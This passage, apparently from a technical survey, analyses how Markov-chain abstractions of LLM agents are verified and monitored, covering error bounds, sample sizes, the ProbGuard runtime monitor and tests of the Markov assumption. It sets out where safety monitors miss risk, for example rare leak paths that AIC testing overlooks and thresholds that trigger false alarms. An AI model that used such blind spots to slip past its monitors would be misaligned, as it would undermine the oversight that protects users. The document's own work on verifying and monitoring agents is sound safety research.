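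The error arises because the probability of failure depends on how many attempts have already failed. A first attempt fails with probability 0.50. Of the tasks that have failed once, 90% are hard, so the next attempt fails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two failures the probability is 0.89, and it keeps rising towards 0.90. Under the Markov condition, a single state has the same failure probability in all these cases.

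Recording more runs would not help, since 0.18 is already the exact long-run frequency. This is misspecification, which, unlike the estimation error from a small number of traces, does not shrink with more data. A statistical test of memory could detect it, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* requires such a test before anyone relies on a fitted chain.

Separate states for easy and hard attempts would make the chain lumpable, but the log records earlier failures, not difficulty. The table's third column therefore comes from a chain with separate states for "no failures yet", "one failure" and "two or more". It is within 5% of the true value even at fifty failures. Three states are enough here because two failures are nearly enough to tell whether a task is easy or hard. Tasks with many levels of difficulty would need more states. The fitted numbers also assume an equal mix of easy and hard tasks,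 so they would be wrong again if hard tasks became more common.

### Guarantees in one direction

The one-state retry chain gives values that are too high for some formulas and too low for others, so they can't serve as upper or lower bounds. An abstraction whose error has a known direction is more useful, even if the error is large.

The theory of such abstractions uses simulation, where one model can match every move another makes but may also behave in ways the other cannot. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) combines simulation with a "safe" fragment of PCTL that permits negation only on labels. If the abstract model simulates the real system and satisfies a formula in this fragment, the real system satisfies it too. If the abstract model violates the formula, the real system may still satisfy it, because the violation may come from behaviour that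 only the abstract model has. *Comparative branching-time semantics for Markov chains* (Baier, Katoen and colleagues, 2005) uses PCTL to characterise both simulation and bisimulation for Markov chains.

The pruned continuation trees of Spieker and colleagues are also abstractions of this kind, because their values are never too high.

In *Three-Valued Abstractions of Markov Chains*, Huth, Piterman and Wagner study abstractions in which a formula can be true, false or unknown. They show that, for some PCTL formulas, a chain can satisfy the formula even though no finite abstraction of it, however fine, gives the answer "true".

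### How the error grows with the number of steps

Approximate preservation allows the members of a group to differ by up to a fixed amount ε. In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence in an Approximate Probabilistic Context*, Bian and Abate (2017) require that all members of a group have the same labels and that their probabilities of moving into any given set of groups differ by at most ε. The merged chain then takes its transition probabilities from one representative of each group.

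To find the error after T steps, imagine running the real system and the chain side by side, starting in the same group. Their probabilities for the next group differ by at most ε in total. It is therefore possible to coordinate the two random draws so that both land in the same group with probability at least 1 − ε. If they do, the same argument applies to the next step. They stay together for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T, and while they are together their labels match. A property that depends only on the labels in those T steps can come out differently only if the two runs separate, so its probability is off by at most

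1 − (1 − ε)^T

| ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

When ε is small, the bound is roughly ε times the number of steps. Even a difference of one percentage point within groups allows an error of 0.63 over 100 steps. To check a 1% limit on harm over 100 steps, an engineer would need ε well below 0.0001. Emadi derives a similar penalty that grows with the number of steps and calls it typically negligible. In Emadi's example of 50 steps with a discrepancy of 0.001 at each, the penalty is 0.1. That is ten times a 1% limit on harm, though it may be acceptable for Emadi's purpose of tracing a wrong answer back to an early step.

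Bian and Abate use a simple case to prove that no general formula can improve on this bound. Suppose a group contains one situation in which an agent never leaks data and another in which it has a 1% chance of leaking data at every step. After 100 steps, the probabilities of a leak are 0 and 0.63, which is exactly the difference the bound allows.

In other systems the actual error is much smaller than the bound. Bian and Abate model the weather at a resort, where the chance of rain depends on the previous day's rain and humidity. They divide humidity into 1,000 intervals and compute the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The chain gives 0.3654, and the exact answer is 0.3658. In the retry example, easy and hard attempts differ by 0.8, so the bound for five attempts is 0.9997, but the actual error is 0.08.

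For formulas without a step limit, a small ε does not by itself ensure a small error. Suppose an agent in one state loops forever, while an agent in another leaves the loop for a harmful state with probability one in a million at each step. The two states are almost identical, but the probability of eventually reaching harm is 0 from the first and 1 from the second. Spork and colleagues give a bound that holds if all states from which harm is unreachable have a label of their own. The error is then at most ε times the expected number of steps until the run reaches harm or one of those states.

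The customer-records agent takes 3.4 steps on average to finish or leak. With ε = 0.01, the error could be 0.034, nearly three times the computed probability of 0.0125. We can be certain that the agent exceeds its 1% limit only if ε is below about 0.0007.

An engineer must also measure ε across the whole group, not just between similar members. Spork and colleagues describe a row of states in which each state behaves almost like the next, but the two ends behave completely differently. For example, if the probability of immediate harm rises by one percentage point at a time across 101 states, neighbours differ by 0.01 and the ends differ by 1. A clustering program that joins neighbours could put all 101 states in one group.

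### Ranges instead of single probabilities

When the members of a group differ, an engineer can give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In the retry example, an attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of five failures in a row is then between 0.00001 and 0.59, and that of fifty is at most 0.0052. The true values, 0.30 and 0.0026, lie inside these ranges. The upper limits are twice the true values, whereas the estimate from the single fitted number was wrong by a factor of 50 for fifty failures.

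*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) builds such interval abstractions for neural networks that have learned to control a system by trial and error. These networks choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on continuous quantities such as position or speed. The method divides the possible values of these quantities into regions and treats each region as an abstract state.

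1. For each region, an optimisation program bounds how low and how high the network's probability for each action can be anywhere in the region. If these two bounds are too far apart, the method splits the region and computes them again for the parts.
2. A second calculation works on whole sets of states at once and finds where each action can lead from the region.
3. The results form an interval Markov decision process, in which transitions have ranges instead of single probabilities.
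4. A model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of the property over everything the ranges allow.

The upper and lower bounds are both sound because the ranges always include the real behaviour. They can be loose because the ranges also allow behaviour that never occurs. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (2026) analyses a related method for systems with random delays. In that method, the model checker may use the worst value in an interval, while the real system draws one at random, so the computed maximum can be too high and the minimum too low.

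Bounding each transition separately loosens the results further. Suppose an agent may leak data by email or through a shared link, each with a probability between 0 and 2% depending on the situation, but the two probabilities always add up to 2%. Separate ranges allow a total of up to 4%. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) also bounds the probability of moving into clusters of states, such as "any leak" in this example, and obtains tighter results from the same regions.

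For language models, the harder problem is finding valid ranges. A valid range must contain the true probability for every concrete state in the group, including unobserved ones. *DARSY* (2026), a tool that builds interval abstractions from samples of an unknown system, states this condition explicitly. It needs two independent batches of samples for each region and action, and assigns the probability of leaving the tracked regions to a sink state. For unknown nonlinear systems, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) assumes a known Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the system's behaviour changes as its state changes. A measurement at one point therefore also constrains nearby points.

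Text has no comparable limit. The state "stove on, agent in the kitchen" covers every transcript that could lead there, whatever the user said earlier. Changing a single word in an instruction can move the probability of the next action from near 0 to near 1, and rewording harmful requests changed one model's harm mass almost as much. Sampling a thousand transcripts gives the lowest and highest probabilities only for those thousand. For an unseen transcript, only the range 0 to 1 is certain, and that range makes the model checker's bounds useless.

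Bounding the network itself, as Bacci and Parker do, would avoid the need for samples. But Gross and Spieker note in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* that such methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. Language models are far larger than typical control networks.

Ranges estimated from past behaviour can also stop being valid when the behaviour changes. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments*, observes that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume fixed data or fully explored states. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the training data contained none of the forklifts that drive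 there.

### Prompts that contain only the current state

An engineer can ensure that the Markov condition holds by giving the language model no access to the past. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this for small games with known rules. The prompt describes only the game and the current position. All histories that end in the same position produce the same prompt, so they lead to the same distribution over next positions and merge exactly. Each state also corresponds to a single text instead of countless different ones.

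The engineer gives the tool the game as a Markov decision process in PRISM's input language, a rule for turning positions into prompts, a rule for reading an action from the language model's reply, and a PCTL formula.

1. Turn the starting position into a prompt and run the language model.
2. Read the action from the reply, or use a default action if the reply contains no valid one.
3. Look up where this action can lead and with what probabilities, and add those positions to the chain.
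4. Repeat for every new position until there are none left.
5. Give the finished chain to Storm, which computes the probability exactly.

Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on three games. In Taxi, a car must reach a gas station before its fuel runs out. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes. Each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and sideways otherwise. In Stock Market, a trader buys, sells or holds shares and must avoid bankruptcy. The last row shows networks trained for each game by reinforcement learning.

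| Model | Runs out of fuel | Falls into the water | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's chain in Frozen Lake contains only four positions and ten transitions. A player who always answers "UP" produces exactly this chain, sliding back and forth along the top row. The shortest route to the goal crosses seven cells, so Mistral never reaches it. Its zero still looks like the best result in that column because the requirement covers only falling into the water, so an engineer should add a second formula for reaching the goal.

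Running the language model took most of the time. Llama's Frozen Lake chain, with 17 states, took 13 seconds. DeepSeek-R1's chain also had 17 states but took more than four hours, probably because this model reasons at length before it answers.

The results are exact only under the strong assumption that the model always uses the same random seed, the number that determines all of a program's random choices. Gross and colleagues fixed the seed to make each prompt always produce the same reply, so the chain contains one action for each position. If the deployed model samples with other seeds, it may choose other actions, which the computed probability does not cover.

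Gross and Spieker had already shown, using networks trained by reinforcement learning, that omitting less likely actions can change the result. In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall while avoiding falling objects, the probability of a collision was 0 in a chain that followed only the most likely action in each position and 1 in a chain that included every action the network might choose. The two chains gave the same results for properties of two other games, Freeway and Avoidance.

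The full chain weights each action by its probability:

P(s → s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in position s, and P(s′ | s, a) comes from the rules of the game. For example, if the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "up" leads to position B with probability 0.2, this action contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving to B.

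Gross and colleagues couldn't do this for language models because Ollama, the program they used to run the models, did not provide next-token probabilities. With these probabilities, an engineer could compute π from a pruned tree for each position. The replies are single words, so little probability should end up in the sink, and the tree's lower and upper bounds would give a valid range for each action. Each state has only one prompt to examine, which avoids the obstacle that makes interval abstractions difficult for ordinary agents.

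The method still needs an environment whose probabilities somebody can write down, which excludes most web pages and human users. It also needs a task that an agent can do without remembering anything. An agent that repairs software would try the same failed fix repeatedly unless the prompt listed its earlier attempts. Adding that list to the state restores the Markov condition, but recording whether each of twenty possible fixes has been tried multiplies the number of states by about a million.

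## How many traces a learned chain needs

Splitting abstract states can restore the Markov condition, but every new state needs recorded moves of its own. If the best fit is the chain that unlimited recordings would give, the total error of a learned chain is at most its misspecification plus its estimation error:

|real − learned| ≤ |real − best fit| + |best fit − learned|

In the retry example, all the error came from the first term because the second was zero. Besides testing fit, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* quantifies the finite-sample uncertainty of a fitted chain, which addresses the second term. The sample sizes below apply only to that term.

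### One probability from complete runs

The usual way to state such a requirement is a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the guarantee is

Pr( |P − P̂| > ε ) ≤ δ

A sample of ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent runs is always enough to estimate the share of runs that end in harm to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 runs, and at least 95% of batches of that size would give an estimate within ten percentage points of the truth.

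This estimate doesn't require a Markov chain, but an engineer may want one anyway, for instance as a component of a larger model. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) proves that learning the chain requires no more data than the estimate alone. The result covers the probability that a system fails before it returns to its starting state, provided that every run eventually does one or the other. A chain built from plain frequency counts gives a failure probability exactly equal to the share of recorded runs that failed. Runs enter each intermediate state as often as they leave it, and the chain splits the flow out of each state in the recorded proportions, so the flow into failure matches the recorded number of failures.

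This equality follows from the counts, so it holds even if the abstract states do not form a Markov chain. But it covers only the probability from the start of a run. The values that a runtime monitor looks up mid-run can still be wrong, as they were when invoices and medical files shared one "exposed" state.

The number of runs for one property doesn't depend on the number of states. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, Bazille and colleagues needed 506 runs of a model with ten billion states. A model whose property had a probability of one half took 38,000. The difference comes from a stopping rule that needs fewer runs when the estimate is close to 0 or 1:

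n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) · [ 1/4 − (|1/2 − P̂| − 2ε/3)² ]

The customer-records agent's true probability of harm is 0.0125, so deciding whether it exceeds the 1% limit requires an ε of about 0.0025. At 95% confidence, the simpler formula requires 295,000 runs and the stopping rule requires about 16,500.

### Small errors in transitions, large errors in reachability

For other questions, accurate transition probabilities do not guarantee an accurate answer. In an example with invented numbers, a simulated car has three states, "driving", "arrived" and "crashed", and spends nearly every time step in "driving".

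| Chain | Keeps driving | Arrives | Crashes | Probability of ever crashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chain | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| Learned from 40,000 steps | 0.9998 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| Learned from 20,000 steps | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

The 40,000 steps contained six arrivals and two crashes. In the chain learned from them, no transition probability is off by more than 0.00005, but the probability of ever crashing is off by 0.25. That probability depends on the ratio of crashes to arrivals, and the recordings contain only eight such events. The 20,000 steps contained two arrivals and no crashes, so the chain learned from them has no path to a crash.

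Bazille and colleagues measure this sensitivity by what they call conditioning. For a target such as "crashed", take the group of states from which the target is possible but not certain. Cond is the lowest probability, over all states in the group, of leaving the group within ℓ steps, where ℓ is the smallest number that makes this probability positive. Suppose the learned chain has the same possible moves as the true one, and the errors in each row of its table add up to at most η. The error in the probability of reaching the target is then less than

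ℓ · η / Cond

To see why, let E be the largest error from any state in the group. Over ℓ steps, the two chains differ by at most ℓ·η. By then, a run has left the group with probability at least Cond, and outside the group both chains agree on whether it reaches the target. Only runs still in the group can add more error, so E ≤ ℓ·η + (1 − Cond)·E, which rearranges to the bound.

The conditioning number B is the largest value of ℓ/Cond over all possible targets. It is an upper bound on the average number of steps a run takes before its outcome is settled. For the car, Cond is 0.0002 and B is 5,000. The chain learned from 40,000 steps has η = 0.0001, so the bound on its error is 0.5, twice the actual error.

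### Guarantees for every formula in a logic

An engineer who doesn't yet know which formulas matter would like a uniform bound, which covers all the formulas of a logic at once, but not every logic allows one.

| What the chain must get right | Possible? | Condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One failure property, chosen in advance | Yes | Every run must end; plain counts are enough |
| All of CTL | Yes | Somebody must know which moves are possible |
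| All of PCTL | No | A tiny error can flip a threshold inside the formula |
| All of LTL | No | A long formula can magnify any error |

Computation tree logic (CTL) resembles PCTL without the probabilities. A CTL formula can refer to states from which a leak is possible, or unavoidable. This depends only on which moves exist, so a chain with the right set of moves classifies those states correctly, and only the probability of reaching them is uncertain. PCTL can also refer to states from which a leak has a probability of at least 1%. If the true probability is 1.01% and the learned one is 0.99%, the chain misclassifies the state, and the probability of reaching such a state can change from 1 to 0. The formula P≤0.01 [ F harm ] has no threshold inside another, so the uniform bound covers its probability, but the verdict can still be wrong if that probability is within ε of 0.01.

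Linear temporal logic (LTL) can describe arbitrarily long patterns along a run. Suppose an agent chooses tool A with probability 0.5 and the learned chain estimates this probability as 0.501. A very long LTL formula can require at least 5,005,000 choices of A in the first ten million. The true probability of satisfying this formula is below 0.001, but under the learned chain it is above 0.999. If the estimate were closer but still inexact, a longer formula would show a similar discrepancy.

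For CTL, Bazille and colleagues require a minimum number of recorded moves out of every state that has more than one successor. This minimum is (1.1·B)² times the number from the stopping rule, with δ divided among these states. The factor of 1.1 allows for Laplace smoothing, which adds at most a tenth to the statistical error. They calculate the smoothing constant from the counts to stay within that limit, so the engineer no longer has to choose it.

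The customer-records agent has a conditioning number of 5, because it leaves "exposed" for good with probability 0.2. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rule requires about 5,200 moves out of "exposed". A run visits that state 0.31 times on average, so collecting them takes about 16,600 runs, whereas 185 runs are enough to estimate only the probability of harm.

Bazille and colleagues compared the two requirements on five test systems at the same ε and δ. The table gives the number of recorded steps, not the number of runs.

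| System | States | Transitions | Steps for one failure property | Steps for all of CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 191 | 1,463 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 991 | 4,159 |
| 3 | 30 | 900 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| 4 | 64 | 204 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
| 5 | 200 | 40,000 | 18,335 | 79,823 |

The uniform guarantee usually requires three to eight times as many steps, but for System 4 it requires 1,351 times as many. System 4 models nine components that fail and get repaired, and they are almost never all broken at once. A CTL formula can describe what happens after such a breakdown, so the recordings must contain many of them. Safety engineers often care most about these rare states. The bounds are also conservative. When Bazille and colleagues repeated the learning 1,000 times on two of the small systems, the failure probability was within ε in 999 and 995 cases, compared with the guaranteed 950.

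The requirement to know every possible move is harder to meet for a language-model agent than for a machine with a blueprint. Recordings cannot fully replace that knowledge. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) considers the related task of certifying that a system reaches its goal with probability 1. It proves that no sample size calculated only from the number of states, the number of actions and the desired confidence is enough, since the one move that makes progress may be arbitrarily rare. If every possible move has a probability of at least p, an engineer can work out how many visits to a state will reveal a given move with confidence 1 − δ. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the formula

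ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

If each visit to the "exposed" state leads to a leak with probability 0.04, it takes 74 visits, or about 240 runs of the customer-records agent, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. For a move with probability 0.00001, it takes about 300,000 visits.

### ProbGuard's method

ProbGuard uses a learned chain to intervene before an agent does harm. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues described the first version in *Pro2Guard* (2025) and revised the method and its guarantee in 2026.

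1. Experts define the unsafe state and choose the predicates. A stove becomes a fire hazard if it stays on while the agent is out of the kitchen for longer than some time limit. The predicates are therefore "stove on", "agent in the kitchen" and "time limit exceeded".
2. Further rules exclude combinations and moves that make no physical sense.
3. The program counts moves in recorded traces and smooths the counts over the allowed moves.
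4. For each abstract state, PRISM computes the probability that the run stays safe from there on.
5. While the agent works, the monitor evaluates the predicates at every step and looks up this probability. If it is below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes.

The monitor can halt the agent, ask the user, or re-prompt the language model with a description of the state and the reason for concern. With θ = 0.7, it would re-prompt the agent if the probability of avoiding an unattended stove from the current state were below 70%. In an example from the 2025 version, the learned chain gives a 4% probability at the start of the task that the microwave will run with a metal fork inside. This rises to 34% once the fork is in the microwave, so a monitor with a 5% risk limit steps in before the agent switches the microwave on.

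Solving the chain from scratch takes 430 milliseconds per decision. Because the chain doesn't change during a run, the program can store the results, which cuts the time to 5 to 28 milliseconds for chains of up to 16 states.

### Household agents

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini at temperature 0. They learned the chain for each task from 30 traces. In the table, a run can count as both unsafe and completed. The last column shows the calculated completion rate if runs were cancelled at random until the unsafe rate fell to the same level.

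| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Completed with random cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 43% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 31% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 8% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 4% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 21% |

Halting at θ = 0.9 nearly eliminates unsafe runs, but mostly because it stops most runs. At every threshold, halting preserves more completed tasks than random cancellation would, so the chain contains information about risk. Some of the halts were still unnecessary, since at least 59.38 − 40.63 = 18.75% of runs were both safe and completed without a monitor, and only 10.42% were completed with halting at 0.9.

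Re-prompting is the more useful result because it cuts unsafe runs by about two thirds and keeps four fifths of the completions. The 2025 version also tested AgentSpec, an earlier tool that applies hand-written rules when a violation is imminent. AgentSpec reduced unsafe runs to 19.79% with no loss of completed tasks. In every hundred runs, re-prompting prevents six more unsafe ones than AgentSpec but completes twelve fewer tasks.

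### Driving and false alarms

The driving tests used Apollo, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic. The unsafe states were collisions and violations of particular traffic laws. In the 2026 version, Wang and colleagues report a warning before every violation. In two traffic-law scenarios, the warnings came up to 15.84 and 13.41 seconds ahead, and the threshold hardly affected these times. For collisions, a higher threshold lengthened the warning time to as much as 38.66 seconds.

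They also ran the monitor on safe drives from six scenarios.

| Threshold θ | Monitor intervenes if predicted risk exceeds | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 100% |

The 38.66-second warning occurs at the high end of this range, where the monitor also flags every safe drive, so the warning has little value. Wang and colleagues recommend θ = 0.3, which caused no false alarms. In their 2025 version, the equivalent setting gave no warning in six of seven scenarios, so its detection rate should be tested again.

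False alarms alone do not prove that the chain's probabilities are wrong. A chain is calibrated if, among all the moments when it predicts a 45% chance of staying safe, 45% of the runs do stay safe. Suppose half of all drives end in a collision and no predicate reveals which ones. A calibrated chain would predict a 50% chance of staying safe throughout every drive, and a monitor with θ = 0.7 would flag every safe drive.

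ProbGuard's predictions for a difficult left turn cluster near the middle. With no priority traffic ahead, the chain gives a collision risk of 47% for a nearly stationary car and 42% for a moving one. With a priority vehicle ahead, the risk for a moving car is 57%. The predicted chances of staying safe are therefore 53%, 58% and 43%, respectively. A threshold of 0.7 triggers an alarm in all three states, 0.5 in one of them and 0.3 in none. If the other chains' predictions also cluster near the middle, the jump from 0% to 100% false alarms mainly reflects where the threshold lies relative to that cluster.

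Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to a high threshold and partly to estimation error. But a high threshold wouldn't cause false alarms if the chain gave safe drives a high probability of staying safe. A 42% risk with no priority traffic ahead may be accurate for a stress test in which collisions are common, but it would be far too high for ordinary traffic, and more recordings of the stress test wouldn't correct it. Wang and colleagues call the probabilities well calibrated because the risk rises when a priority vehicle is present, but this supports only the order of the predictions. To check their values, they would have to group moments by predicted risk and count how many in each group were followed by a collision.

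### Thirty traces and the guarantee

The experiments used 30 traces per scenario. Wang and colleagues calculate how many traces a guarantee would require at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Guarantee | Conditioning number | Traces required | Traces used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, one property, plain counts | not needed | 185 to 1,016 | 30 |
| Household, all of CTL, smoothed | 1 to 481 | 530 to about 100,000 | 30 |
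| Driving, all of CTL, smoothed | 10⁷ to 10⁸ | impractical | 30 |

The driving chains are real examples of the car that rarely leaves its state. At each step they stay in the same state with probability above 99.9%, and the probabilities of moving to another state are below 0.00001. With a conditioning number of 10⁷, the rule for all of CTL would require more than 10¹⁵ moves out of a state, so Wang and colleagues use plain counts for driving and accept a guarantee on only one property. The upper figure for households may be too low, because the same rule requires about 13 million moves out of a state for a conditioning number of 481, and 100,000 household traces are unlikely to contain that many.

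The 2025 version left the conditioning number out of its stopping rule. In its example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a state with 400 recorded moves needs 1,087. That is enough to estimate the transitions out of the state, but not the probability of reaching harm. With a conditioning number of 10, a guarantee on that probability would take about 130,000 moves. The 2026 version includes the conditioning number in the rule.

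With thirty traces, a single probability can be estimated to within about 25 percentage points at 95% confidence. If none of the traces is unsafe, the true unsafe rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The monitor's mid-run predictions can be even less certain, because only some of the 30 traces pass through a given state. The CTL guarantee also assumes that the allowed moves are exactly those with a nonzero probability, but ProbGuard's rules allow every move that makes physical sense. Suppose an agent never leaves a waiting state, but the rules allow a move from there to an unsafe state. Smoothing gives this move a small probability, and the chain's probability of eventually reaching the unsafe state becomes 1 instead of 0.

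Wang and colleagues reply that the bounds describe what formal certification requires, and that the monitor was effective with much less data in their experiments. This is a fair defence of the monitor, because anyone can test it on new cases, as they can the classifiers LUNA and ReGA. But the measured unsafe rate of 14.07% with re-prompting does not certify the probabilities that triggered the interventions, and a threshold of 0.9 does not mean that the runs it lets through are at least 90% safe.

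*SafetyDrift* also evaluates its chain as a monitor. On 72 test traces, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. The 95% confidence intervals are 83–99% for detection and 5–27% for false alarms. These figures don't depend on a Markov assumption, but they apply only to tasks like the ones in the test.

Collecting enough traces for the guarantee would not remove the error from a misspecified abstraction. Wang and colleagues state that their bounds cover estimation error but not the error from an inadequate abstraction, such as one that omits delayed effects. The chain in *SafetyDrift* shows how a coarse abstraction can distort results. When it pools all tasks, an agent at the "mild" risk level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, while one at the "critical" level has only a 29.5% chance. This reversal occurs because "mild" states appear mostly in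 research and communication tasks, where every recorded run ended in a violation. More traces from the same mix of tasks would confirm the reversed order.

Learning a separate chain for each type of task removes the reversal but leaves each chain with only a fraction of the data. The code-debugging category has 67 traces and two violations. Its estimated risk is below 5% from every state, but two violations in 67 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

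## Testing whether the Markov assumption holds

Engineers can test whether a learned chain is misspecified before they rely on it. They can check whether the previous state still helps predict the next one when the current state is known, whether the transition probabilities change during a run, and whether the chain correctly predicts how long new runs take to succeed or fail.

### Comparing shorter and longer memory

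A second-order chain bases the next move on the last two states instead of one. It always fits the recorded traces at least as well as a first-order chain, because it has more probabilities to adjust. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this advantage:

AIC = 2k − 2ℓ

Here k is the number of probabilities that can vary freely, and ℓ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted chain gives to the recorded moves. Lower values are better. The two chains differ by

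ΔAIC = AIC₂ − AIC₁ = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

and a positive difference favours the first-order chain.

Suppose a coding agent's tests fail 100 times, 50 after a small edit and 50 after a rewrite. The agent then either fixes the code or gives up. It fixes the code 40 times after a small edit but only 20 times after a rewrite. A first-order chain uses a single fix probability of 0.6 and has a log-likelihood of −67.30. A second-order chain uses 0.8 after a small edit and 0.4 after a rewrite. Its log-likelihood is −58.67, but it has one more free probability. Moving from the first-order to the second-order chain changes the AIC by 2 − 2 × 8.63 = −15.3, so we reject the first-order chain.

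With only ten failed tests in the same proportions, the log-likelihoods would differ by 0.86 and ΔAIC would be +0.3. The test would then accept the first-order chain, even though the agent's behaviour had not changed.

### Success times and TraceToChain

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of durations, such as the number of steps to success in recorded runs and in runs simulated from the chain. For every number of steps d, it computes the share of each set that finished within d steps. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares over all d. If 60% of the recorded runs and 52% of the simulated ones finish within eight steps, and no other gap is larger, D is 0.08. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets come from the same distribution. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that the distributions differ.

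*Measuring the Unmeasurable* combines both tests in a program called TraceToChain, released in April 2026.

1. Build a learned chain from clustered steps and smoothed counts, with success and failure as its final states. The clustering uses features such as the type of tool and any error code, and the program chooses the number of clusters that separates the steps best.
2. Compare first- and second-order chains by AIC.
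3. Compare the chain's success times with the recorded ones by the KS test.
4. Accept the chain only if ΔAIC is positive and the p-value is above 0.05.

The KS test alone would not be enough. On 15 sets of artificial traces from a second-order chain, it rejected none of the fitted first-order chains, while AIC rejected all of them. Success times contain little information about the route a run took, and success rates have the same limitation for real agents. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve the same share of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but divide their steps very differently between editing and testing.

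TraceToChain's main experiment used seven sets of 400 traces, modeled on agent frameworks such as ReAct and AutoGPT. The program built a Markov chain from half of each set and used it to predict the share of runs in the other half that succeed within d steps. The predictions were never off by more than 0.053, and the smallest p-value was 0.78.

However, the traces in this experiment came from Markov chains, with noise added to the features. The results show that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when one generated the traces, but they give no evidence that real agents behave like Markov chains. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves raw traces from SWE-bench and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench for future work, because the step features do not yet have stable definitions.

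A Markov abstraction could pass the KS test on real traces and still have large errors. With at most 200 held-out runs per set, the test rejects only gaps of roughly 0.10 or more, and it is even less likely to reject when many runs take the same number of steps. It also uses only successful runs, so it cannot detect errors in the predicted time to failure or harm. Even the measured error of 0.053 is more than five times a 1% limit on harm.

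AIC can miss rare paths because it adds up the evidence from the whole chain. For example, an agent with five working states and two final ones has 5 × 6 = 30 free probabilities in its first-order chain and 25 × 6 = 150 in its second-order chain, so AIC penalizes the second-order chain by 240 more. If this agent opens confidential records 100 times, it might leak them once in the 90 cases where it arrives by the usual route and three times in the 10 cases where it arrives by an unusual one.

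Separating the two routes raises 2ℓ by 10.4. If no other transition depends on earlier steps, chance fluctuations raise it by about 120 more. The total of 130 is far below the penalty of 240, so the test accepts a chain with a 4% leak rate, although 30% of the visits by the unusual route ended in a leak. A separate test of this one state would carry a penalty of only 2, so it would reject the merged rate. Engineers should therefore test the states that lead directly to harm one at a time.

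### Tests on real conversations and reasoning

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, tested for longer memory in the replies of three open models. They asked series of questions on similar topics and recorded whether each reply showed a given behaviour, such as refusing to answer. On one set of harmful requests, a model that had just refused did so again with probability 0.90, compared with 0.33 after a reply that was not a refusal. To measure the influence of the reply k turns back, they computed

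Δ_k = P(refusal | last k replies were refusals) − P(refusal | last k − 1 were refusals, the one before was not)

In a first-order chain, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are zero. Simhi and colleagues found that both were positive on average across the models, though much smaller than Δ₁. A chain with only the states "refused" and "answered" is therefore an approximation.

The extra memory may not come from the language model. Two refusals in a row can indicate a sensitive topic, which makes a third refusal more likely even if the model ignores its earlier replies. Carryover largely disappeared when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics. The topic did not explain all of it, though, because the previous reply still influenced Llama-3.1-8B's answer when they kept the question the same. Labeling errors can also look like memory. The program that searched for typical phrases mislabeled about 6.5% of sampled replies.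 When labels are unreliable, the last two labels give more information about the true state than the last one alone, even if the true states form a first-order chain.

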